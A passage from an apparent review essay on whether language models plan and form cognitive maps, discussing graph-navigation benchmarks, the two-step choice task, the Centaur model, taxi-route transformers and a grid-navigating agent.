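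The detour is easier than its name suggests because the prompt describes the alternative route, through rooms 7 and 8, just before it mentions the blocked door. Tolman's rats had to work out for themselves that two familiar routes shared a blocked stretch.

A later experiment shows how much the order of the description matters. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave four models chains of up to 1,536 connections, in which each node led to only one other. The models did well on short chains but quickly got worse as the chains grew. Listing the connections in the order a traveler would use them made all four nearly perfect. Two were reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Success in a maze described in walking order is therefore weak evidence of planning, even for models newer than GPT-4.

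### A missing map or a failed search

CogEval's evidence against planning comes mainly from the community graphs. In one task, GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a node in a neighboring cluster, and it failed all 30 attempts at temperature 0. A model gives nearly the same answer every time at this temperature, so the 30 failures are little more informative than one. But at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, GPT-4's success rate still never exceeded 10%.

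Momennejad and colleagues describe three kinds of mistakes. The models invented connections, went around in loops, and chose needlessly long routes, sometimes taking several steps to reach a room next to the start. GPT-4 invented connections in more than 20% of its four-step plans. Yet the models did well when asked only to list which rooms were connected.

The researchers took this as evidence that the models do not understand cognitive maps and therefore cannot plan consistently. The results also fit a model that has the right connections but searches them badly. To find a route in a community graph, a model has to follow several branches, remember which nodes it has visited, and compare the lengths of the routes it finds. A mistake at any step can produce a loop or a detour. Invented connections are harder to explain by poor search, although a model that loses track of its position during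 a search might make up a plausible room number.

The number of nodes alone does not explain the failures. The models did worse on the seven-node tree than on the larger version of the six-room maze, and worse on the 15-node community graph than on the 16-node one, which has more paths between clusters. GPT-4's score fell from 0.99 on one-step paths to 0.55 on three-step paths. If it had repeated the one-step task three times with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 0.97. This comparison is rough because the conditions may not have covered the same mix of graphs, but it suggests that choosing among branches was much harder for GPT-4 than reading off a single connection.

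If search is the problem, telling a model how to search should help. Momennejad and colleagues tried adding general descriptions of two search methods to the prompt. Breadth-first search checks every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backtracking. Both descriptions helped GPT-4 find shortest paths within a cluster. For paths to a neighboring cluster, only the breadth-first description helped, only slightly, and only at temperature 0.5.

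A reasoning prompt, which asks the model to work through the problem before answering, had a much larger effect in one shortcut condition. GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 1.00, and GPT-3.5's from 0.52 to 1.00. The wording of the original shortcut question may have caused part of the difficulty. It asks which room leads to the most money, but room 2 and the new room 7 both lead to the same 50 dollars. Room 7 is the better answer only if the model assumes that a shorter path is better, which isn't stated in the prompt. A reasoning prompt may help a model infer the intended question as well as plan.

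In the portal version of the shortcut, GPT-4's score fell from 0.54 to 0.50 with the reasoning prompt. The 0.50 had a spread of zero, so every dialogue got exactly half marks. GPT-4 probably missed the same part of the task each time, or the scoring never credited that part, which seems more likely than unreliable planning. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern. The older davinci-003 fell from 0.49 to 0.09 on the ordinary shortcut with the prompt, so the prompt helped only some of the models.

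In another experiment, GPT-4 had to divide the nodes of a 15-node graph into clusters. It did better when the clusters had more internal connections and worst when each cluster was a simple line. If dense connections were what confused GPT-4, they should have made this task harder, so Momennejad and colleagues take the result as further evidence that it did not understand the graphs. But extra connections make clusters easier to recognize, while in a path-finding task they add branches to search, so the two results are compatible.

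This shows that the conclusion about planning is better supported than the conclusion about maps, but not that GPT-4 had a good internal map. GPT-4 could not reliably find multi-step routes in these graphs on its own. Wrong answers alone cannot show whether it lacked a usable representation of the graph or a reliable way to search one.

### Dividing the work among several model calls

One way to separate the two explanations is to organize the search outside the model. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2024) introduces the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) and tests it on the 15-node community graph from CogEval. MAP calls GPT-4 repeatedly, with a different prompt for each role. The actor proposes the next move, and the monitor checks whether the connection exists. If it doesn't, the actor has to propose another move. The evaluator estimates how far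 a room is from the goal, and the orchestrator decides whether the goal has been reached. Ordinary program code runs the loop and keeps track of the plan. In most of the graph tasks, it also searches two moves ahead along two branches and picks the more promising one.

The researchers compared MAP with GPT-4 alone, both without examples and with two or three solved examples in the prompt. The figures are percentages of problems solved without an invalid move.

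| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with solved examples | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Two-step path | 75 | 74 | 100 |
| Three-step path | 40 | 74 | 100 |
| Four-step path | 20 | 42 | 95 |
| Detour | 54 | 38 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 48 |

The samples were small, with 20 problems for each path length and 13 for each of the other tasks, but the rise from 20% to 95% on four-step paths is too large to put down to chance. MAP did not use its look-ahead search on the path tasks, and GPT-4 with solved examples scored only 42%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from asking for one move at a time and checking each move. GPT-4 evidently had enough information about the connections to answer these smaller questions correctly, which supports the view that it failed at search. A version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, *A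 brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, similarly concludes that language models can often perform the separate parts of planning but struggle to coordinate them.

The solved examples in the main test seem to have helped more by supplying pieces of the route than by showing a method for finding one. All the reward problems used the same graph and the same two reward rooms, and only the starting room varied, so a solved example showed a route to the room the model had to reach. When Mondal and colleagues took the examples from the seven-node tree instead, GPT-4 solved 51% of the problems, about as many as with no examples, while MAP still solved 80%.

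MAP did well except on reward revaluation. Only the sizes of the two rewards change in this test, so a planner should do about as well as before, but MAP dropped from 100% to 48%, slightly below GPT-4 with solved examples. The prompt already contained solved routes to the old goal when the rewards changed. These may have led the model to choose the wrong room, although the study did not test this. Whatever the cause, a system that searches well in an unchanged maze can still adapt poorly when a goal changes.

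MAP's results reflect the performance of the whole system, not GPT-4 alone. The program stored the plan, repeated the cycle and compared the options, the parts of planning that GPT-4 had handled badly. The results therefore do not contradict CogEval's finding that GPT-4 could not plan reliably on its own.

### Reasoning models on larger graphs

The CogEval scores are for models from 2023, and no known study has rerun the test on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026. The closest later tests also describe a graph in the prompt, but the graph stays the same. So they can show whether models have become better at searching a graph, but not how well they handle revaluation or a blocked route.

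On graphs of moderate size, reasoning models do much better than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Rameshkumar and colleagues used an older set of path-finding problems with at least 26 nodes per graph and required a complete, valid route. GPT-4o solved 75% of the problems, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved 96% and 99%. *GTA* (2026) covers a wider range of graph problems, including shortest paths among 14 to 20 nodes. GPT-4o scored 44% to 48% on these problems, depending on how the prompt presented the graph, and o3-mini scored 87% to 90%.

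Switching reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, tested models on graphs from real networks such as street maps and flight routes. One group of tasks required exploring many paths, for example to count all the nodes within a certain distance. On graphs with 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3-32B got 51% of these tasks right with reasoning and 16% without it, scored on its most frequent answer to each problem. The best model tested reached 89%. These graphs are several times larger than CogEval's, so the failures of 2023 are weak evidence of what current models can do with a 15-node graph.

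Larger graphs do not always require more search. In the older problems that o3-mini nearly always solved, the start and goal were usually only a step or two apart. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the correct first step. If a start node has two branches and one ends immediately, the choice is clear almost at once, however long the other branch is. If both go on for 50 steps, a model may have to follow them a long way to find out which leads to the goal.

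They created new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start. Every model did well at short lookaheads, but its accuracy dropped abruptly to zero or near zero as the lookahead increased. The reasoning models stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the others, but their accuracy also fell sharply at roughly 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. The more powerful o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none with more. CogEval's routes were only a few steps long, far shorter than the lookaheads at which the reasoning models' accuracy fell.

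The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 of them it had overlooked a connection that was in the prompt, and in 5 it had ignored one of the branches at the start. They also examined 20 cases where it gave a wrong route, and 16 of those involved an invented connection. Invented connections were also one of GPT-4's characteristic mistakes in CogEval. R1 made them on problems with lookaheads of at least 300, although it could find routes reliably in smaller graphs. An invented connection can therefore result from an overlong search and does not prove that a model cannot use a graph.

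R1 and o3-mini seem to have stopped working on the problems too early. They rarely reached their length limits, so a lack of room to write does not explain their failures, and they tended to write less as the problems got harder.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026) found something similar in much newer models. Tran and Saparov gave eight models long prompts describing scientific papers and their references, and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. On paths of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance and mostly answered "no". More reasoning effort did not reliably help. The prompts contained a lot of irrelevant text, such as code and passages from books, so the models had to find the relevant facts before they could connect them. This makes the test harder than one that gives a plain list of rooms and doors.

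## The two-step choice task, learned from feedback in the prompt

In the two-step task, the learner makes many choices and must rely on a record of its earlier choices and what happened after each one. CogEval's prompts instead supplied a map and required one answer. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the task in 2011 to separate model-based from model-free control in people. It produces informative choices throughout a long session, whereas a devaluation experiment gives one informative test per animal.

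### A treasure on the wrong planet

In a popular version of the task, a player looks for treasure in space. The player first chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. On 70% of trips, the ship lands on the chosen planet (a common transition), and on 30% it lands on the other one (a rare transition). The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. The transition probabilities stay fixed, but each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning which aliens are worth visiting.

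The most revealing trial is one in which the player boards the ship to X, lands on Y by chance, and gets treasure there, because the two kinds of learner should then choose different ships.

For simplicity, suppose each planet has only one alien, all values start at 0.5, treasure counts as 1 and junk as 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model-free learner raises the value of the ship it boarded from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves the other ship at 0.5, so it boards the ship to X again. (Researchers usually give the model-free learner in this task a rule that carries the final reward straight back to the first choice, whereas the Q-learning rule in the six-room maze passes a reward back one step per trip.) The planner raises the value of planet Y to 0.75, then weights each planet's value by the chance that a ship will land there. The ship to X is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and the ship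 to Y is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the planner switches to the ship to Y.

The table gives the values of the ships to X and Y, in that order, after each possible result of boarding the ship to X.

| Result of the trip | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Lands on X, treasure | 0.75, 0.5: repeats | 0.675, 0.575: repeats |
| Lands on Y, treasure | 0.75, 0.5: repeats | 0.575, 0.675: switches |
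| Lands on X, junk | 0.25, 0.5: switches | 0.325, 0.425: switches |
| Lands on Y, junk | 0.25, 0.5: switches | 0.425, 0.325: repeats |

The learners behave differently only after rare transitions. The model-free learner responds to the outcome alone, while the planner also takes into account the state in which it received that outcome.

A successor learner would behave much like the planner here. It stores the prediction that the ship to Y leads to planet Y on 70% of trips, and that prediction stays correct because only the rewards change. Like outcome devaluation, the two-step task can therefore provide evidence against a plain model-free learner, but it cannot show that a learner works through the consequences when it chooses.

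### From choices to a score

Real players are less consistent than the learners in the table, so researchers look at how often a player repeats the first choice after each kind of trip. One common method is a regression:

stay = b0 + b1 × treasure + b2 × common + b3 × treasure × common

Here "stay" is the probability of boarding the same ship again, and "treasure" and "common" each equal 1 or 0. The coefficient b3 measures how much more a treasure increases the player's tendency to repeat the choice after a common transition than after a rare one. It is zero for the model-free learner in the table and positive for the planner.

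The other method fits a mixture of the two learners to the player's whole sequence of choices. It calculates the value of each ship as

Q(ship) = w × Q-planner(ship) + (1 − w) × Q-model-free(ship)

and usually adds a bonus for repeating the previous choice. A computer then searches for the mixing weight w, along with settings such as the learning rate, that makes the player's actual choices most probable. A pure planner has a w of 1 and a pure model-free learner has a w of 0. Daw and colleagues found that people fall in between, and many later experiments with the original task found the same mixture.

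A high score does not mean that a player wins more. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated both learners on the original task with the best settings they could find. The model-free learner got treasure on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, while a player choosing at random would get it on 50%. The ships go astray so often, and the aliens differ so little in how often they give treasure, that planning brings no measurable advantage. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion from its own simulations.

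### GPT-3 plays the game

Binz and Schulz (2022) appear to have been the first to give a language model this task, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, a preprint later published in *PNAS*. They ran 200 games of 20 rounds each with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model then available. After every round, a program added the model's choices and their results to the prompt. The model could learn about the game only from this record.

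The later benchmark CogBench followed their method, and its paper includes an example prompt. The prompt first explains that the player travels to foreign planets for treasure, that the aliens' chances of providing it change over time, and that the goal is to collect as much as possible. A diary of earlier trips follows. In one entry, the player set out for planet Y, landed on planet X instead and got treasure from an alien there. The prompt then asks which ship the player wants to take. It doesn't give transition probabilities or explain why a ship might land on the wrong planet.

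Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 was less likely to board the same ship again after a rare transition led to treasure, and more likely to board it again after a rare transition led to junk. Both results match the planner's column in the table, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

The statistics support the more modest conclusion that GPT-3 took the transition into account, but they are not evidence that it lacked a model-free tendency. The 200 games contain 3,800 opportunities to repeat a choice, which matches the combined size of the two tests. One test therefore seems to compare common with rare transitions on rounds that ended in treasure, and the other seems to do the same for junk. A player who mixed model-based and model-free control, as people do, would show the same differences. The junk result was also much weaker than the treasure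 result (t = 2.33 against 6.16).

GPT-3 must have used the outcome as well as the planets' names, because simply repeating words from the prompt would not explain its choices. In a slot-machine game, Binz and Schulz had found that it favored machines that appeared more often in the record, which they attributed partly to its training to predict the next word. In the space game, a common transition puts the same planet's name in the diary entry twice, as the ship's destination and as the place of arrival. Copying frequent words would therefore make GPT-3 repeat its choice more often after common transitions than after rare ones, whatever the alien gave it. But when the alien gave it junk, GPT-3 repeated its choice less often after common transitions.

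The 200 games are also less varied than 200 participants would be. Binz and Schulz set the temperature to 0, so the games differed only in their random transitions and rewards. A different wording of the prompt might have produced different behavior. In the same study, small changes to well-known reasoning puzzles caused GPT-3 to make serious mistakes, and the researchers warned that the same could be true of their games. They also found that GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions on a standard test of reflective thinking, which fits poorly with the idea that it plans deliberately.

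### Thirty-five models and a human yardstick

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 35 language models and seven psychological experiments. Each model played 100 two-step games of 20 days each, again at temperature 0. The researchers used b3 to measure "model-basedness" and rescaled it so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

The commercial models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored well above people. A score above 1 means that a model's choices followed the planner's pattern more strongly than people's did. Because people use a mixture of strategies, GPT-4's high score means it was less like a person in this respect, but doesn't show that it played better.

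Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that good performance in this task can indicate model-basedness, but they also note in their task description that model-based and model-free strategies earn about the same reward on average. If performance and model-basedness are correlated across language models, it can't be because planning earns more reward. Perhaps a model that reads the diary accurately is better both at picking aliens and at connecting each treasure with the planet where it was found.

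Larger language models were more model-based. In a regression across all 35 models, the coefficient for the number of parameters was 0.48 ± 0.22. The amount of training data and additional training on code had no clear effect. The models were not all independent cases, because 24 were versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 or built on it, though the regression accounted for this. For some closed models, whose makers had not published their sizes, the researchers used the best available estimates.

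Many of the models had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. Across CogBench's ten behavioral measures, the average distance between these models' behavior and people's was 11.7% smaller than for the other models. They were also better at judging how likely their own choices were to be right. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not claim that this training made language models more model-based.

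The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2 with two prompts that asked for reasoning. Asking the model to break the problem into smaller steps raised its model-basedness score by an average of 65%. Asking it to "take a step back", identify the key principles and then reason from them raised the score by 119%. The researchers describe these as initial observations from a small set of models.

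The GPT-3 and CogBench scores come from models released by 2023, none of which were reasoning models. Because the scores cover only these older models and one kind of prompt, they are a poor guide to how today's systems perform.

### Ships named after their destinations

The prompt gives a language model an easier way to produce the planner's pattern. Each ship is named after the planet where it usually lands, so the model does not have to learn the common transitions from experience. It can board the ship named after the last planet if that planet provided treasure, and the other ship if it provided junk.

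Akam and colleagues described a learner of this kind years before anyone gave the task to a language model. Their "reward-as-cue" learner uses the way one trial ended as a signal for the next. It distinguishes four situations (treasure on X, junk on X, treasure on Y and junk on Y) and uses ordinary model-free learning to find out which ship to board in each. It ends up with a fixed habit for each situation and never predicts where a ship will land, yet its choices would match the planner's in all four rows of the table above. Networks trained only by model-free reinforcement learning can also show this pattern.

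In the original task, the reward-as-cue learner showed the pattern only weakly, because a single treasure on X is a poor sign that the ship to X is currently the better choice. The pattern was much stronger in a simplified task, where the good planet gave treasure 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The weak result in the original task is less reassuring when the player is a language model. The model does not need to learn the rule from thousands of rewards, because the ships' names suggest it and ordinary text often describes people returning to places where they found something valuable.

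A model that strictly followed the rule would get the highest possible b3 in the regression above. It would always repeat its choice after a common transition with treasure or a rare one with junk, and never otherwise. Treasure would raise the probability of repeating from 0 to 1 after a common transition and lower it from 1 to 0 after a rare one, so b3 would be 1 − (−1) = 2. A planner that also considered older trips would sometimes choose differently and score lower. GPT-4's high score could therefore come from careful planning or from a rule that uses only the last line of the diary. The reasoning prompts might likewise have made models plan more or apply the rule more consistently.

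The two can be told apart by looking at earlier trials, because the reward-as-cue learner depends only on the previous trial, while the planner's earlier rewards continue to influence its choices and fade gradually. The tests on GPT-3 and the CogBench score both used only the previous round, although the diaries contained up to 19. But looking further back would not reliably distinguish the planner from another learner that Akam and colleagues simulated, which keeps a running estimate of which planet is better and has a fixed habit for each possibility. Its choices look very similar to the planner's even over several trials, and the researchers could separate the two only by fitting detailed models of both.

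Changing the transitions is a stronger test. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a fixed habit of boarding a certain ship after treasure on X stops working, while a planner can adapt by updating its transitions. A prompt could use ships called "red" and "blue" and swap their usual destinations partway through the game. A language model would then also have to learn the connections from the diary, which the original names make unnecessary.

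Experimenters who simplify the game for language models should also be careful with the regression, because Akam and colleagues found a positive b3 in the simplified task even for the ordinary model-free learner. When this learner strongly prefers a ship, that ship is usually the right one, and the right ship is more likely to produce treasure after a common transition or junk after a rare one. These results therefore tend to follow choices the learner was going to repeat anyway. Adding a regression term for whether the choice was correct removed the false signal. In the original task, whose probabilities Binz and Schulz used, the effect was tiny. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise warn that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free learner look partly model-based.

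### What the player thinks the game is

Conversely, a planner with the wrong idea of the game can look model-free. Suppose a player boards the ship that usually flies to X, but lands on Y and finds treasure. If the player concludes from this one trip that the ship now flies to Y, it makes sense to board the same ship again. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner that revised its beliefs about the transitions too quickly chose this way, with a strong general tendency to repeat rewarded choices.

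Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that such misunderstandings explain much of the apparent model-free control in people. They began this work after an earlier experiment, recounted in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, in which rewards had negative effects on people's choices that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, including a reason for the rare transitions, people behaved almost like pure planners. The researchers also simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the task and showed that the usual analysis could classify them as a mixture of model-based and model-free learners.

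The groups were small, with 21 people playing a version about magic carpets and 24 playing the spaceship version. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free control, so clearer instructions may not remove model-free control altogether. It is less controversial that instructions matter a great deal. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) titled their study *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*.

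A language model gets its instructions for the task from the prompt. The CogBench prompt mentions that the aliens change over time but not that ships sometimes land on the wrong planet. A model that reads about a ship to Y arriving at X might reasonably suspect that the ship has a new route. A low score could then reflect a misunderstanding of the game, so it would not show that the language model had learned a value for each ship and was ignoring the planets.

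Another reason to be careful with the term "model-free" here is that the model-free learner in the table keeps only one number per ship, whereas a language model can reread the entire diary before every choice. The language model may compute something like a ship's value as it reads, but we can't tell from its choices alone. A low b3 means only that it responded to the diary roughly as a model-free learner would respond to its experience.

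Researchers could test for misunderstanding by giving the same language model several versions of the prompt. They could state the 70 and 30 percent transition probabilities in one, explain in another that asteroids sometimes force a ship to land elsewhere, and leave both out of a third. If the score rose sharply with an explanation, the earlier low score would probably have come from confusion. But an explanation would also give the model the transitions that it would otherwise have to learn from feedback.

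### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A language model can also predict a human player's choices in the two-step task instead of making its own. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model built to make such predictions. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychological experiments, including the two-step task. They proposed Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of human cognition.

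The measure of success was the average negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice, averaged over decisions. Lower is better. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving both options a probability of one half scores 0.693. Centaur was trained on the choices of people who played the spaceship version and tested on those of people who played the magic-carpet version, where it scored 0.51. A mixture of the two learners, fitted to spaceship players, scored 0.61, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.63. These scores mean that Centaur gave a typical human choice a probability of about 60%, the mixture 54% and plain Llama 53%.

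When Centaur played the game itself, its simulated players also ranged from mostly model-free to mostly model-based, similar to the range among humans. Its score in this experiment means something different from GPT-3's, because Binz and Schulz asked GPT-3 to collect treasure, whereas Centaur was trained to imitate people, including any mistakes and misunderstandings in their play.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to treating this success as evidence that Centaur thinks as people do. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's answers with a theory of how people reach theirs just because the answers are the same. Very different processes can produce the same choices, and a close match is unsurprising because Centaur was trained to match people's choices.

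They support the objection by comparing Centaur with what theories of reinforcement learning require of a human player. They count it in Centaur's favor that it can keep earlier events available while it makes a choice. But its weights do not change as it plays, its memory has no limit comparable to a person's, and it has no explicit procedure for combining transition probabilities with the values of the planets. They rate Centaur's overall cognitive plausibility at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

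This part of the argument depends on what counts as having the right mechanism. A model with fixed weights can still learn within its context, and researchers have found signals resembling reward prediction errors inside a Llama model during this task. Da Pelo and colleagues infer from how Centaur computes its answers that it has no planning procedure, but they did not search inside the network for a representation of the transitions. Their analysis shows that nobody built such a procedure into Centaur, but training could have produced one.

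They also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general-purpose models that had no special training on Psych-101. Software retrieved the relevant part of a file describing the task's rewards and added it to each model's prompt. The models responded to 150 trials, with two decisions in each. Since the researchers could not always read the models' probabilities, they asked for every decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's choice. Llama 4 Maverick came closest to Centaur, with a score of about 0.54. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o scored 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. The difference from Centaur was statistically significant for every model except Maverick, but the researchers call the comparison approximate because they had to estimate how much Centaur's results varied. These are the most recent models in the experiments described here, but the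 scores measure their agreement with people, not how model-based their own play would be.

A control experiment makes the near match with Centaur less impressive. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, hardly better than guessing. A person choosing a ship does not yet know what the trip will bring, so the models' earlier success seems to have depended heavily on information that human players lacked. The near match is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models can predict people as well as Centaur does. But it does illustrate the ascription fallacy, because the models came close to people's choices largely by using a file that no human player had seen.

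## Detours and navigation by models that act in grids and street maps

Tolman's rats showed their learning by running, and the models in this section also act step by step. The experimenter can push a model off its route, rearrange the layout or hide most of it. These models have to keep track of where their moves have taken them, unlike a model in CogEval, which answers a detour question from a written description and only has to name a room.

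### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to give driving directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW", then a marker for arrival. The networks were trained to predict the next direction. Their training data included no ordinary text and no street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

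Taxi records give only the pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes in three ways. One network learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, and a third from random walks through the city. For the noisy routes, the researchers slightly changed the street lengths, roughly imitating the effect of traffic.

All three networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of trips they had not seen in training, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of each network's choices with random legal turns, with a fixed probability at each turn, and the network had to continue from there. They always left a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. The table gives the share of valid rides.

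| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In the first row, a single detour seems to have made nearly every ride in which one occurred invalid. The shortest-route training set has 120 million tokens (here, mostly single directions) in 2.9 million rides, or about 38 turns per ride. With a 1% chance of a detour per turn, only about a third of rides that long would contain any, yet the share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points.

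### What ordinary accuracy hides

A network that has seen only shortest routes can do well by learning how such routes usually continue. After a forced turn, the route so far includes a kind of mistake that never occurred in training, so the usual continuations no longer apply. A driver with a map would not have this problem, because the streets ahead depend only on where the taxi is now.

The test of whether each turn is legal is also very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

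The researchers therefore also compared pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination. A network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect map would score 1 on this measure. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the noisy one 0.05 and the random-walk one 0.50. The same study found this pattern in general-purpose language models given puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the equivalent comparison, between different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible.

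The advantage of random walks recalls Blodgett's rats, which learned about the maze while wandering through it without food. Shortest routes show efficient ways to reach places, but they rarely show what happens after a bad turn. The random-walk network also trained on about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network. This is probably not the main reason for its success, though, because the noisy network trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route network and handled detours no better than it did. The result was similar for the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

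In these tests, unlike in Tolman's detour maze, no street is ever closed. A learner that had stored the best turn for every combination of position and destination could recover from any forced turn without planning, as long as it knew where it was. Success would therefore show that a network can track its position, but not that it uses model-based control. To test for model-based control, an experimenter could close a street, let the network encounter the closure once, and see whether it avoids the approach to that street on a later trip from a different starting point.

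### The impossible street map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by a network's directions. They asked the random-walk network, the best of the three, for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program then placed the routes on the real intersections, adding false streets only where no real street fit the route. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and some that would have needed flyovers to cross others.

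A network with a good map could, in principle, produce such a drawing by making a few mistakes. Vafa and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree, based on the random-walk network's internal activity. They could tell from this activity which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed this activity to represent a different intersection next to the destination, the network usually chose the turn that was correct from there. They argue that the network has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it.

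According to their analysis, the network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. The signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has driven at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This almost never happens in training, but it is much more common in the rides used to draw the map, and forced detours also cause it. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become dominant, and the network chooses a turn that would be legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. These errors are not random, which may be why the random errors in the earlier check gave a cleaner map.

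When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of successful detour rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of rides still failed. Their defense also applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy, and the network completed none of their detour rides, so the conclusion that it lacks a usable map still holds.

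The design of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task and found that adding layers helped a great deal but widening them hardly helped. It also chose test trips that required no longer planning than the training trips, because a failure to plan can otherwise look like a faulty map. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, networks with as many layers as the original random-walk network but a quarter of its width completed 77.5% to 78.5% of the detour rides.

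### A language-model agent in visible grids

The taxi networks had to learn Manhattan's layout through training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead showed an agent the whole layout at every step. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model small enough that researchers could examine its internals. The layout was a grid of text characters marking walls, open squares, the agent's position and the goal, and the agent moved one square at a time.

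The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Wall density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops) in steps of 0.2. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended if the agent took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. A standard search algorithm calculated the best moves from every square, so the researchers could score each move as well as the outcome.

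The agent made one of the best possible moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Averaged over all sizes, its accuracy was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in mazes. Its choices also varied more from run to run as the grids became harder.

The researchers then changed the grids in ways that should not affect a competent navigator. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference on any measure, so the agent probably had no strong preference for, say, moving right or starting at the top. But each changed grid was a new problem with its full layout in the prompt, so the agent had no earlier route to abandon. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how it would respond to a detour or a revaluation.

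Three further layouts added a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent fetched the key it needed in every run. The second had no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves took it closer to the key. The third had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up this key in 67.3% of runs.

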